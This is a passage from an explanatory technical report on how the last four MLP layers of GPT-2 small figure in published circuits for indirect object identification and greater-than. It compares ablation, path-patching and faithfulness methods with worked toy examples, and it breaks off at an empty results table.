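# Late MLP layers in the known circuits of GPT-2 small

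## GPT-2 small's last four MLP layers and how circuits are tested

GPT-2 small is the smallest of the GPT-2 language models, which OpenAI released in 2019. Given a piece of text, it assigns a score to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It is much smaller than current models, but its weights are public and fixed, so anyone can download it, study its internals and check earlier measurements. Researchers have used it to trace which internal parts carry out particular small tasks, and they call such a set of parts a circuit.

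A circuit in GPT-2 small can include attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, or feed-forward layers), and the role of the MLPs in the last four layers differs greatly between published circuits. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) traced a circuit for comparing years and attributed the comparison itself to those MLPs. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a circuit for picking the right name in a sentence. They included only attention heads in the circuit and left every MLP running outside it. The two tasks may need different machinery, or the two teams may have tested in ways that were bound to produce different answers. Judging the second possibility requires knowing both the model and the tests.

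### Inside the model

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, and each layer holds 12 attention heads followed by one MLP. Head 9.1 is head 1 in layer 9, and MLP 9 is the MLP of that layer. MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11 are the late MLPs.

A vector of 768 numbers, the residual stream, runs through all the layers at every token position. It starts as the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position. Each head and each MLP takes the stream as input and adds its own output to it. When researchers say that a component "reads from" or "writes to" the stream, they mean only this. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, lightly simplified, layer $l$ updates the stream at token $t$ in two moves:

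$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\big(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\big)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\big)$$

In each layer, the heads add their outputs before the MLP runs, so the output of head 9.1 is part of the input to MLP 9 but not to MLP 8. After layer 11, the model applies layer norm, which subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned linear map. The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix to get one number, the logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. No head or MLP comes after MLP 11, so it affects predictions only through these final steps.

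An MLP layer first applies its own layer norm to the stream. It maps the 768 numbers to 3,072, passes each of these through a function called GELU, and maps the result back to 768. Each of the 3,072 hidden units is a neuron. If $\hat{x}$ is the normalised input, then

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} a_i\, v_i + c, \qquad a_i = \text{GELU}(w_i \cdot \hat{x} + b_i).$$

Here $w_i$ holds the neuron's input weights, $b_i$ is a constant, $a_i$ is its activation, $v_i$ is its output vector of 768 numbers, and $c$ is a constant vector that belongs to the whole layer. Training fixed all of these except $a_i$, which depends on the text. GELU multiplies a number by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. It leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, with a shallow dip to about −0.17 in between. A neuron that fires therefore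 adds its fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation, and a neuron that does not fire adds almost nothing. Hanna and colleagues conclude that an activation can scale a neuron's effect on the possible next tokens but cannot change the shape of that effect.

Because the sum is exact, it is reasonable to hope for a neuron-by-neuron explanation of an MLP. The four late MLPs have 4 × 3,072 = 12,288 neurons to explain.

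An MLP cannot collect information from elsewhere in the sentence. In the equations above, the MLP term depends only on the stream at position $t$, while the attention term depends on the stream at every position from 1 to $t$. If a computation at the last word needs something from the fourth word, a head has to copy it over first. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with an invented circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize".

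### Two tasks and two metrics

The name task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small averages 3.56 and prefers the correct name 99.3% of the time. Probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the logits, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

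The year task is greater-than. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a two-digit number above 32. The tokenizer splits a year like 1732 into "17" and "32", and Hanna and colleagues kept only years that split this way. At the final "17" the stream starts out with no trace of the 32, which a head must bring from its own position. The metric is the probability difference,

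$$\sum_{y > YY} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y \le YY} p_y,$$

where $YY$ is the start year's last two digits and $p_y$ the probability of the two-digit answer $y$. It runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small reaches 81.7% on 10,000 examples. A model that always answered 99 would score perfectly, so the study adds a second measure, cutoff sharpness, which is $p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$. Such a model would score about zero on it.

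Percentages from the two tasks are not directly comparable. The logit difference depends on only two tokens, so a component that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally contributes nothing to it, even if that component is the reason the model predicts a name. The probability difference covers a hundred possible answers and levels off as it nears 1, so the same change in the logits affects it less when the model is already confident.

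### Ablation on a network of three components

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablation, which means replacing its output with something else and measuring how the metric changes. A made-up network small enough to calculate by hand shows how much the result depends on the choice of replacement.

Suppose the residual stream is a single number that starts at zero, and its final value is the score. Head A copies a number from another position and adds it to the stream. That number is 3 on the original prompt and 1 on an alternative prompt. MLP B reads A's output and adds that number plus 1. MLP C comes last and adds the amount by which A + B exceeds 4, or zero if it doesn't. On the original prompt, A, B and C contribute 3, 4 and 3, so the score is 10. On the alternative prompt, they contribute 1, 2 and 0, so the score is 3.

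Now ablate B on the original prompt.

| Replacement for B's output | B | C | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Mean over the two prompts | 3 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Value on the alternative prompt | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

The rows after the first are zero ablation, mean ablation and patched ablation (also called resample ablation or activation patching). Component B is the same in all three, but its measured importance is 7, 2 or 4, depending on the ablation.

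Zero ablation gives the largest drop because it removes everything B does, including the 2 points that B supplies on either prompt. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, and they object that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a component's average output as a constant. Mean ablation keeps what is constant across a set of reference prompts and removes what varies. For their reference set, they filled the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name was the right answer, and averaged within each template to preserve the grammar.

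Patched ablation removes only the difference between two prompts. For the greater-than task, Hanna and colleagues changed the start year in the second prompt to end in 01. If the original start year ends in 32, a component that normally raises the logits of years above 32 will, once patched, raise those of all years above 01, including the wrong answers 02 through 32.

The result also depends on the direction of patching. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish "noising", which inserts values from the alternative prompt into the original run, from "denoising", which does the reverse. Noising B loses 4 of the 7 points that separate the two prompts. Denoising B (running the alternative prompt with B set to 4) gives 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, which restores only 3 of the 7 points. Noising tests whether B is necessary to keep the behaviour, while denoising tests whether B is sufficient to restore it.

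### Direct and indirect effects

Changing B also changes C, because B's output is part of C's input. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) calls the full drop the total effect. The direct effect is the part that goes straight from the component to the output, and the indirect effect is the part that goes by any other route.

Path patching separates direct from indirect effects by replacing a component's output only along chosen connections. If the final sum receives B's alternative value of 2 while C still receives the original 4, the score falls from 10 to 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, so the direct effect is 2. If C receives the alternative value and the final sum receives the original, the score is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the indirect effect is also 2.

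*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the method by rewriting a network so that each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. Head A affects the score along four paths: directly, through B, through C, and through B and then C. Patching any one of them lowers the score by 2 points, but patching all four lowers it by 7 rather than 8, because C cannot fall below zero. The effects of separate paths need not add up to the total effect, and in a network with thousands of GELUs they generally will not.

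"Direct" also has two meanings in the literature on GPT-2 small, which differ in whether effects that pass through later MLPs count. Wang and colleagues wanted to know which heads affect the output without the help of other heads. They replace one head's output with its value on the alternative prompt, hold every other head at its original value, and let all the MLPs recompute. They record what arrives at the receiver, which may be the end of the stream or the input to another head, and in a last run overwrite only that receiver. A path from head to MLP to logits therefore counts as direct. Hanna and colleagues use the strict sense, in which the path from MLP 10 to the logits bypasses the heads and the MLP of layer 11. For head A in the small network, the strict direct effect is 2. By the procedure of Wang and colleagues it is 7, because that total includes what the MLPs B and C do with A's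 output. Both numbers are correct, but the larger one doesn't measure what A does alone.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a related ambiguity. An earlier component may affect the output only through a later one, or it may affect the output by itself while the later one amplifies or damps the signal. Path patching can distinguish these cases, but ordinary patching of whole components gives the same result in both.

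### Reading an output with the logit lens

A drop in the score shows that a component contributes but gives little idea of what it contributes. To find that out, researchers use the logit lens. They multiply the component's output by the unembedding matrix and look at which tokens' logits it raises or lowers. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the same matrix gives that neuron's fixed pattern over the vocabulary.

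Layer norm complicates this, since the model rescales the whole residual stream just before unembedding. McGrath and colleagues hold the scaling factor at its value from the original run, so the logits are a simple sum of the components' contributions. They show that the lens reading then corresponds to the direct effect. Hanna and colleagues applied the lens without that correction, then checked their neuron-level readings by path patching and found the same patterns at a different scale.

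In the small network, the logit lens gives 4 for B, the same as B's direct effect under zero ablation. This reading leaves out the 3 points from C, although C would contribute nothing without B. The logit lens can therefore understate the importance of a late MLP that mainly prepares the input of a later one.

### Faithfulness

Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit's performance then matches the full model's. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) express faithfulness on the name task as the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's.

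Suppose someone claims that A and C form the circuit and B is irrelevant. From the table above, the faithfulness of this circuit is 30% with zero ablation, 80% with mean ablation and 60% with patched ablation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a stricter scale, on which 0% means no better than patching every path. On that scale the 60% becomes 1 − 4/7, or 43%.

For the late MLPs, it matters more whether the test ablates MLPs at all. Suppose the claimed circuit is A alone, and the researcher ablates other heads but lets all MLPs run. This example has no other heads, so the score stays at 10 and faithfulness is 100%, even though B and C supply 7 of the 10 points. If a test never ablates the MLPs, leaving them out of a circuit can't lower its measured faithfulness.

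Miller and colleagues classify ablation tests by six choices, and by their account the two GPT-2 small studies differ on four. The name study ablates whole heads with mean values and distinguishes token positions. The year study ablates paths through heads and MLPs with patched values at all positions. Both run the original prompt and ablate what lies outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues varied such choices for the name circuit, its measured faithfulness was above 100% under some combinations and below zero under others.

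Miller and colleagues argue that none of these methods is the single right one. Their example is a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew in advance because a compiler had written it into the weights. In that algorithm, one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys that information, so by that test the connection belongs in the circuit. Patched ablation leaves it intact, since positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection can be left out. Which circuit is correct depends on whether working out positions is part of the task, and the researcher has to decide that. For a circuit that picks "Mary" over "John", the researcher likewise has to decide whether it should also explain why the model expects a name.

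### Three questions about an MLP

A full account of a late MLP includes whether the layer matters for the task and what it writes. Ablation and path patching test whether the layer matters, subject to the choices above. The logit lens partly shows what the layer writes, by identifying the tokens that its output raises and lowers.

Explaining why each contributing neuron fires when it does takes different evidence. One has to trace the neuron's input weights back to the heads and earlier MLPs whose outputs make up its input, and show why the sum of those outputs activates the neuron on some prompts but not on others. In the small network, C fires when A + B exceeds 4, which is known only because the example included the rule. Zero-ablating C causes a 3-point drop on the original prompt and no drop on the alternative, and many other rules would give the same two results.

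## Deciding what the MLPs do while attention heads are tested: indirect object identification

Ablating an attention head changes the input to the MLP in its own layer and to every later MLP, so the researcher has to choose what those MLPs do during the test. The researcher can recompute them, so that they run as usual on the altered residual stream, or freeze them, so that each MLP's output keeps its value from the original run. A third option is to ablate them, so that each outputs zero or an average whether or not the head is intact.

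Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit of "Mary", a late MLP subtracts 0.4 in response to the head's output, and nothing else affects this logit. The intact model then gives 0.6. Now suppose we remove the head.

| The MLP during the test | Logit with the head | Logit without the head | Effect of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Frozen | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| Ablated (set to zero) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

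The head's effect is 0.6 if the MLP is recomputed, which is what the model loses without the head, and 1.0 if the MLP is frozen, which is what the head itself writes. But freezing puts the model in an odd state, where the MLP subtracts 0.4 in response to a head that is no longer there. Ablating the MLP also gives 1.0 here, but it changes the starting score from 0.6 to 1.0. In a real model, freezing and ablating can give different results, because ablating an MLP also changes what later heads and MLPs receive.

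The choice matters just as much for faithfulness. If the claimed circuit is the head alone, it scores 0.6 out of 0.6, or 100%, when the MLP runs during the test, and 1.0 out of 0.6, or 167%, when the MLP is set to zero. If the MLP added 0.4 instead of removing it, the same circuit would score 100% with the MLP running and 71% with it set to zero. Freezing is a poor choice for this kind of test because a frozen MLP still outputs what it computed from the original prompt. If the MLP added 0.4, an empty circuit would still score 29% with the MLP frozen.

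### The circuit of 26 heads

The circuit that Wang and colleagues described in 2022 finds the names in the sentence, drops the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. It has 26 attention heads in seven classes.

In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", three duplicate token heads (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) attend from the second "John" to the first. Four induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) detect the same repetition by another route, using information that two previous token heads (2.2 and 4.11) copy to the word after the first "John". Both routes produce a signal about the position of the first "John".

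At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, with S for "subject") collect that signal and write it into the stream. The signal changes the queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends, of three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0). The name movers therefore attend to "Mary" rather than "John" and copy that name. Two negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) instead lower the logit of the name they attend to. The remaining eight heads are backup name movers, which mostly matter once a researcher has removed the regular ones.

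Some of the evidence for this account doesn't involve the late MLPs. To check that name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position just after MLP 0. They multiplied it by the weights that determine what the head writes, applied the final layer norm and the unembedding, and looked for the name among the top five tokens. It was there more than 95% of the time for each of the three name movers, against less than 20% for an average head. No MLP after MLP 0 enters this calculation, so the finding that these heads copy names doesn't depend on MLPs 8 to 11. The late MLPs could still change how much the copying affects the model's output, and whether it is enough to produce the model's answer.

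### Which connections include a late MLP

Wang and colleagues never intervene on an MLP in their main experiments. Their reason is that only attention heads move information between positions, and the task depends on moving names. Their path patching freezes the other heads but recomputes the MLPs, so a connection they call direct can pass through several MLPs.

Which ones follows from the order of the layers.

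| Connection | Late MLPs that recompute along it |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token and induction heads to S-inhibition heads | none |
| S-inhibition heads to the queries of 9.6 and 9.9 | MLP 8 |
| S-inhibition heads to the queries of 10.0 | MLPs 8 and 9 |
| 9.6 and 9.9 to the logits | MLPs 9, 10 and 11 |
| 10.0 and 10.7 to the logits | MLPs 10 and 11 |
| 11.10 to the logits | MLP 11 |

The early part of the circuit, which detects the repeated name, therefore does not depend on the late MLPs, but everything from the S-inhibition heads onward may. The late MLPs can affect the result for the S-inhibition heads in two ways. They can alter the signal on its way to the name movers' queries. The last run of the procedure then recomputes everything after those queries, so the outputs of MLPs 9 to 11 also change in response to what the misdirected name movers write.

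The effect that path patching assigns to head 9.9 therefore corresponds to 0.6 in the toy case. Wang and colleagues also took the other kind of measurement, corresponding to 1.0, by multiplying the head's output by the unembedding vectors of the two names, which skips all later MLPs. Across 500 samples, the more a name mover attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. This correlation shows that the head copies what it attends to, but not how much later MLPs add to or cancel the copied signal.

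### What the 87% covers

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues kept the 26 heads at the positions where the circuit uses them and replaced every other head output with its mean over the three-name prompts. The average logit difference fell by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's value. All twelve MLPs ran at every position, so the 87% figure is for the 26 heads together with all twelve MLP layers.

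The MLPs left running cannot bring in the answer from elsewhere in the sentence, and the test replaces the output of every head outside the circuit with an average. The 87% is therefore good evidence that the 26 heads carry enough information about the names to the last position. It is weak evidence that only heads process that information once it arrives, because the score would be the same if the MLPs were amplifying, reshaping or partly cancelling it.

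The study's two other tests share this limit. To test completeness, the researchers remove the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model and compare the results. An automated search found sets for which the results differ by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is missing something. But the MLPs run in both the circuit and the full model, so the mismatch must come from heads outside the circuit, though those heads may act through MLPs.

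The effect in the toy example also appears in the minimality test, which checks that every head in the circuit is needed. With both negative name movers removed, the circuit's logit difference is 4.07, or 114% of the full model's. Leaving out a component that lowers the logit difference makes a circuit look better than the model it describes. If one of the late MLPs also lowers it, none of these tests would reveal this, because none of them leaves that MLP out.

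Miller and colleagues showed that this circuit's faithfulness score depends strongly on the method. They point out that the published circuit consists of heads and specific connections between them, but the published score comes from replacing whole heads, so they began by retesting the circuit connection by connection. They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform.

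Anyone testing a connection between two heads has to decide whether it includes routes through the MLPs. A connection from head 8.6 to head 9.9, for example, could mean only what 8.6 adds to the residual stream, or it could also include the route through MLP 8. A diagram containing only heads does not show which is meant.

If someone did ablate the MLPs, the result would also depend on the replacement value. Every three-name prompt still calls for a name at the end, so replacing an MLP's output with its average over such prompts would keep whatever the MLP contributes to predicting that a name comes next.

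### Removing the MLPs themselves

In Appendix J, on the role of MLPs in the task, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated each MLP layer in turn. They also path-patched each layer to measure its direct effect on the logits. They describe the ablation as measuring indirect effect, but in this report's terms it measures the total effect.

Their written results are short:

- Without MLP 0, the logit difference changes sign, so on average the model prefers "John".
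- Without any other single MLP, little changes.
- Without MLPs 1 to 11 all together, the logit difference is −1.1, about as bad as losing MLP 0 alone.

The effect of MLP 0 has little bearing on the late layers, because MLP 0 runs before every head from layer 1 onward and removing it changes the input to nearly everything in the model. The other two results are more surprising. Each of the other eleven MLPs seems dispensable on its own, but removing all eleven lowers the logit difference by 4.66 points, from 3.56 to −1.1. At −1.1, the wrong name is about three times as likely as the right one, and Wang and colleagues say the model can't do the task in this state. They leave a closer study of the MLPs to future work and list the effect of MLPs among the things they do not understand.

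### How small single effects can add up to a large one

The simplest explanation is that the effects of the eleven MLPs add up. If each contributed equally and independently, it would account for 0.42 points, or 12% of the normal logit difference. A drop that size could easily seem minor next to the effect of MLP 0, but eleven of them would produce the whole collapse.

The MLPs may instead back each other up. Suppose MLP 9 adds 3 points to a logit, and MLP 10 adds whatever is still needed to bring the total to 3. Removing MLP 9 makes MLP 10 supply the 3 points, while removing MLP 10 changes nothing because MLP 9 has already supplied them. Each MLP alone therefore has a total effect of zero, but the pair has an effect of 3. The attention heads behave somewhat like this, since removing all three name movers reduces the logit difference by only 5%.

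Removing a single MLP can also have little effect on attention even when removing all of them has a large one. When a head chooses between two names, the ratio of the attention they get depends exponentially on the gap between their attention scores. If "Mary" leads "John" by 6 points, with eleven MLPs contributing 1 point each and other components contributing −5, the head gives "Mary" 99.8% of its attention. Removing one MLP reduces the lead to 5 points and the share to 99.3%, but removing all eleven reduces them to −5 and 0.7%, so the head copies the wrong name.

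All three explanations are compatible with the appendix, because they predict much the same results for single removals. The negative joint result fits the attention account well but doesn't prove it. If the model had only lost the information that separates the two names, we might expect a logit difference near zero. A clearly negative value suggests that something is promoting "John".

Misdirected attention can do that. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues ablated no MLPs. They replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with outputs from prompts in which the two names had switched roles, so that both the position and the identity of the repeated name were wrong. The name movers then attended to the subject, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16.

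### Why the joint test doesn't isolate layers 8 to 11

Seven of the eleven ablated layers are MLPs 1 to 7, which could cause the collapse to −1.1 on their own, so this result doesn't prove that the late MLPs matter for this task. MLPs 1 to 7 run before the S-inhibition heads in layer 8 and before the name movers. They also run at the positions of the names, so they affect what later heads read there. If replacing their outputs with averages garbles the signal the S-inhibition heads receive, the name movers will attend to the wrong positions, and the logit difference can turn negative even if MLPs 8 to 11 contribute nothing.

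The result could also mean the opposite, that the model can do without the early MLPs as a group but not the late ones. Or either group might be enough, so that the model fails only when both are removed.

Two more runs would separate these cases. The first would ablate MLPs 8 to 11 together and leave MLPs 0 to 7 running, and the second would ablate MLPs 1 to 7 and leave the late ones running. Wang and colleagues report neither. If the logit difference stayed near 3.56 without the late MLPs, the early ones would have to be involved in the collapse, either alone or as one of two groups that can each compensate for the loss of the other, and the second run would show which. If it fell to about −1, the model would need the part of the late MLPs' output that varies between prompts to do the task.

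Even a large drop would not show whether the late MLPs work on the answer directly or help the name movers find it, because MLPs 8, 9 and 10 each feed the heads in all later layers. Only MLP 11 has no heads after it. To separate the two effects, the researcher would have to repeat the run with the heads in layers 9 to 11 frozen. The result also depends on the positions at which the researcher ablates an MLP. Ablating MLP 8 everywhere changes the name movers' keys and values at "Mary" and "John", while ablating it only at the final "to" changes their queries and leaves those two positions intact.

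### The MLPs in three studies from 2026

Researchers still use this task as a test case, and they have kept the original study's treatment of MLPs in newer work with quite different aims.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a network's mechanism. One of their examples is the number of heads that carry the answer in this task. They take two prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, so the right answers are opposite. They then run the model on one prompt, but replace the outputs of a chosen set of heads at the last token with those from the other prompt. The swap succeeds if the model prefers the other prompt's answer.

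They tried all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. GPT-2 small needs three heads for a success rate above 90%, and no single head or pair among all 144 is enough. Five models with the same architecture, differing from one another only in random seed, need two heads each. The contrast with 26 heads is smaller than it looks, because the swap happens at the last token, after earlier heads have detected the repetition. The result therefore counts the heads that deliver the answer but not the earlier ones that compute it.

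MLPs are never among the candidates. The swap replaces only head outputs, which suggests that the MLPs after them recompute as usual. If so, "three heads suffice" means that three heads suffice together with whatever the late MLPs do with their output. The success rate is also a coarser measure than the logit difference, because it depends only on which name has the higher logit. An MLP that halved the logit difference on every prompt would leave the success rate unchanged.

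He and colleagues put much of their effort into addressing sampling error. Reading the success rates directly off 100 prompts produces claims that are false by half a percentage point 38% of the time, and with 2,000 prompts this still happens 16% of the time. Their procedure keeps the error below a level fixed in advance. That guarantee applies to the claim as the experiment defines it, including its treatment of the MLPs. Their theory also implies that if two hypotheses about the late MLPs predict the same outcome for every head swap, no number of swaps can distinguish them, and one would have to intervene on something else.

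In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts and compared its internal state when it succeeded and failed at the task. They passed the residual stream at the input to layer 8 through a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to re-express the stream as a few active features out of 24,576. None of the late MLPs has run at that point, so the features describe what MLPs 8 to 11 are about to receive, not what they do.

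In the audit, the model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts where the object was "the keys", and on 19 of the 255 prompts with the seven other objects. One feature, which carries an automatic label about cryptographic keys, was almost inactive except on the "keys" prompts. To test whether this feature disrupts the search for the right name, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi subtracted it from the residual stream and let the model run on. Accuracy on the "keys" prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%, so the feature accompanies the failures but does not cause them by itself.

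They suggest, as one possible interpretation, that the computation has already gone wrong by layer 8, but they do not claim to have established this. The layer they chose can't settle the question. A simple classifier on the raw stream at this point separates failures from successes well (an area under the ROC curve of 0.929, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but it could do so largely by detecting the word "keys". The name movers, in layers 9 and 10, and the late MLPs all come after the reading, and any of them might respond badly to a signal that is harmless until then. Replacing the late MLPs' outputs on a "keys" prompt with those from a matching "a drink" prompt would be a direct test.

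The audit reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small and describes this as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the two studies measure accuracy differently. The 99.3% in the original study is the share of prompts on which the right name beats the other name. The audit requires the first word that the model generates to be the right name, so it also counts a failure when that word isn't a name at all. Exact match therefore depends partly on whether the model predicts a name, which the logit difference doesn't measure. If late MLPs contribute to that prediction, exact match could reflect their contribution.

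In the third study, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built an agent on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.1. The agent receives the components of a known circuit, designs its own experiments and describes what each component does. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5, then judges whether the descriptions match those of the human researchers.

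For indirect object identification, the agent receives 18 heads, which are the published 26 without the backup name movers, and no MLPs. For greater-than, also in GPT-2 small, it receives eight heads and MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11. Its tools can patch an MLP and apply the logit lens to one, so it could technically examine the late MLPs on both tasks. It examines them only for greater-than because the researchers take each circuit's components as given. Even an agent that matched the human findings perfectly would therefore repeat the human choice of which components to leave out.

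Haklay and colleagues worried that the models might be recalling the literature, so they asked both models to describe the circuit without running any experiments. Claude Opus 4.1 listed most of the heads and their roles. GPT-5's long answer includes the sentence "MLPs play a relatively minor role compared to these heads". That sentence is a recollection, so it isn't experimental evidence. The prompt printed with Claude's answer is about which attention heads are part of the circuit and what each one does, and it doesn't mention MLPs.

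The rest of GPT-5's answer is also unreliable. It credits the circuit to Anthropic, but most of the people who discovered it worked at Redwood Research. It also says head 10.7 suppresses the subject's name, which would help the model, but Wang and colleagues found that 10.7 lowers the logit difference. "Relatively minor" is a fair summary of the single knock-outs after MLP 0. It is wrong for MLPs 1 to 11 together, because the model prefers the wrong name without them. The original experiments support neither answer for MLPs 8 to 11 as a group.

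## Measuring what each late MLP contributes: the greater-than circuit

Wang and colleagues intervened on MLPs only in an appendix, and never on the late ones as a group. For the year task, Hanna and colleagues treated MLPs as candidates for the circuit from the start. They worked backwards from the logits, patching connections through MLPs 11, 10, 9 and 8 until they reached the attention heads that supply the start year. Their method gives separate estimates of a late MLP's direct effect on the logits and its effect through later MLPs.

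### Year-span prompts and their 01 counterparts

The year-span prompts all begin like "The war lasted from the year 1732", with "war" replaced by any of about 120 nouns, such as "siege" and "marriage". GPT-2 small's probability difference averages 81.7% (standard deviation 19.3%), and its cutoff sharpness averages 6.0% (standard deviation 7.2%). The model's most likely answer was always a valid year. But the standard deviation of the sharpness is larger than its average, so on many prompts the probabilities don't jump clearly at the start year.

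These baselines differ somewhat between studies. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), O'Neill and Bui measured 76.96% and 5.57% for the same unaltered model. The weights are identical, so the difference between studies must come from the prompts or the scoring. A circuit's score therefore means little without the full model's score on the same prompts.

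The 01-inputs are the matching prompts whose start year ends in 01. They have the same length as the originals and differ from them in one token, so any output from one run can replace the corresponding output in the other. The low number makes mistakes easy to see, because a patched component promotes many wrong years. If the start year had ended in 90, a patched component would have promoted 91 to 99, which are right answers for nearly every prompt. The tokenizer keeps 1700 as a single token, so 01 is the lowest ending in that century that splits the same way as the originals.

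Both prompts call for a two-digit number, so patching with 01-inputs doesn't measure any contribution a late MLP makes to predicting a number rather than some other token.

The size of a drop also needs careful interpretation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can hurt performance. It can delete information the model needs, or it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. For example, suppose the start year is 40 and the model spreads its probability evenly over the next 30 years, for a perfect score of 1. If it lost all information about the start year and spread its probability evenly over all hundred answers, it would score 0.59 − 0.41 = 0.18. If it acted as if the start year were 01, it would favour 02 to 31, which are all wrong, and score −1.

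Replacing a component's output with its value on a 01-input can do both kinds of damage. Li and Janson still suggest that closely matched prompts may be the best of the earlier methods for isolating deletion, because the matching keeps the rest of the model from receiving incoherent signals. In the year task, the heads that read the start year attend to it rather weakly when it is 01, so the patched signal is also weaker than that of a typical year.

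### Patching each direct path to the logits

The first search covered all 144 heads and all 12 MLPs. The final residual stream is the sum of their outputs and the embeddings, and the embeddings at the last position contain no information about the start year. Anything that directly affects the answer must therefore be one of these 156 components.

For each candidate in turn, Hanna and colleagues replaced what it sends to the logits at the last position with its value on the 01-input, while later layers still received its original output. To save computation, they ran this search on 490 prompts, five for each start year. MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11 were the most important direct contributors, together with head 9.1.

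This design prevents later MLPs from compensating for the one being tested, which may happen when MLPs are removed one by one, as in the name study. For example, when only MLP 9's direct path is patched, MLP 10 still receives MLP 9's original output.

The four MLPs can't do the task alone, though, because heads have to bring them the start year.

### Working back from MLP 11 to the heads

To find what feeds the late MLPs, Hanna and colleagues patched every earlier component again, along the routes that pass through one late MLP at a time. They started with MLP 11 because it has only one route to the logits. MLP 10 has two, one direct and one through MLP 11, and they patched both at once to capture everything a component contributes through MLP 10. The number of routes to the logits doubles with each earlier MLP, counting only routes whose intermediate steps are MLPs.

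| Late MLP | Routes to the logits | Main contributors to its input |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 11 | 1 | MLPs 8, 9 and 10 |
| MLP 10 | 2 | MLPs 8 and 9 |
| MLP 9 | 4 | MLP 8 and head 9.1 |
| MLP 8 | 8 | heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11 |

The start year therefore enters the late MLPs in two places. Six heads in layers 5 to 8 supply it to MLP 8, and head 9.1 supplies it to MLP 9. MLPs 10 and 11 rely mostly on the outputs of the late MLPs before them. Using transcoders, Dunefsky and colleagues also traced the input of MLP 10 back through head 9.1. Several of the heads also contribute directly to the logits, though less than the MLPs do, and Hanna and colleagues included those connections in the circuit.

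Sources differ slightly on which heads belong to the circuit. The paper's text lists the seven above, but the conference poster by Hanna and colleagues lists eight, adding head 6.1. The paper's appendix includes head 6.1 only as an extra part needed for a different prompt. Later studies mostly copy the list of eight, so "the greater-than circuit" can mean either version. Both versions include the same four MLPs.

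The main circuit stops at these heads and doesn't explain how they get the year. In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues continued the search at the position of the start year's last two digits. The heads' values there, which are the content the heads copy, depend mostly on MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Patching the values with 01-inputs destroyed the circuit's performance, while patching the queries and keys, which determine where the heads attend, reduced it by only 15%. The late MLPs play no part in this earlier stage.

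### Direct and indirect effects

Hanna and colleagues then measured how much performance falls when a late MLP sends its 01 value only to the logits, and how much when it sends that value only to the later MLPs.

| Late MLP | Drop from patching the direct path | Drop from patching the paths through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
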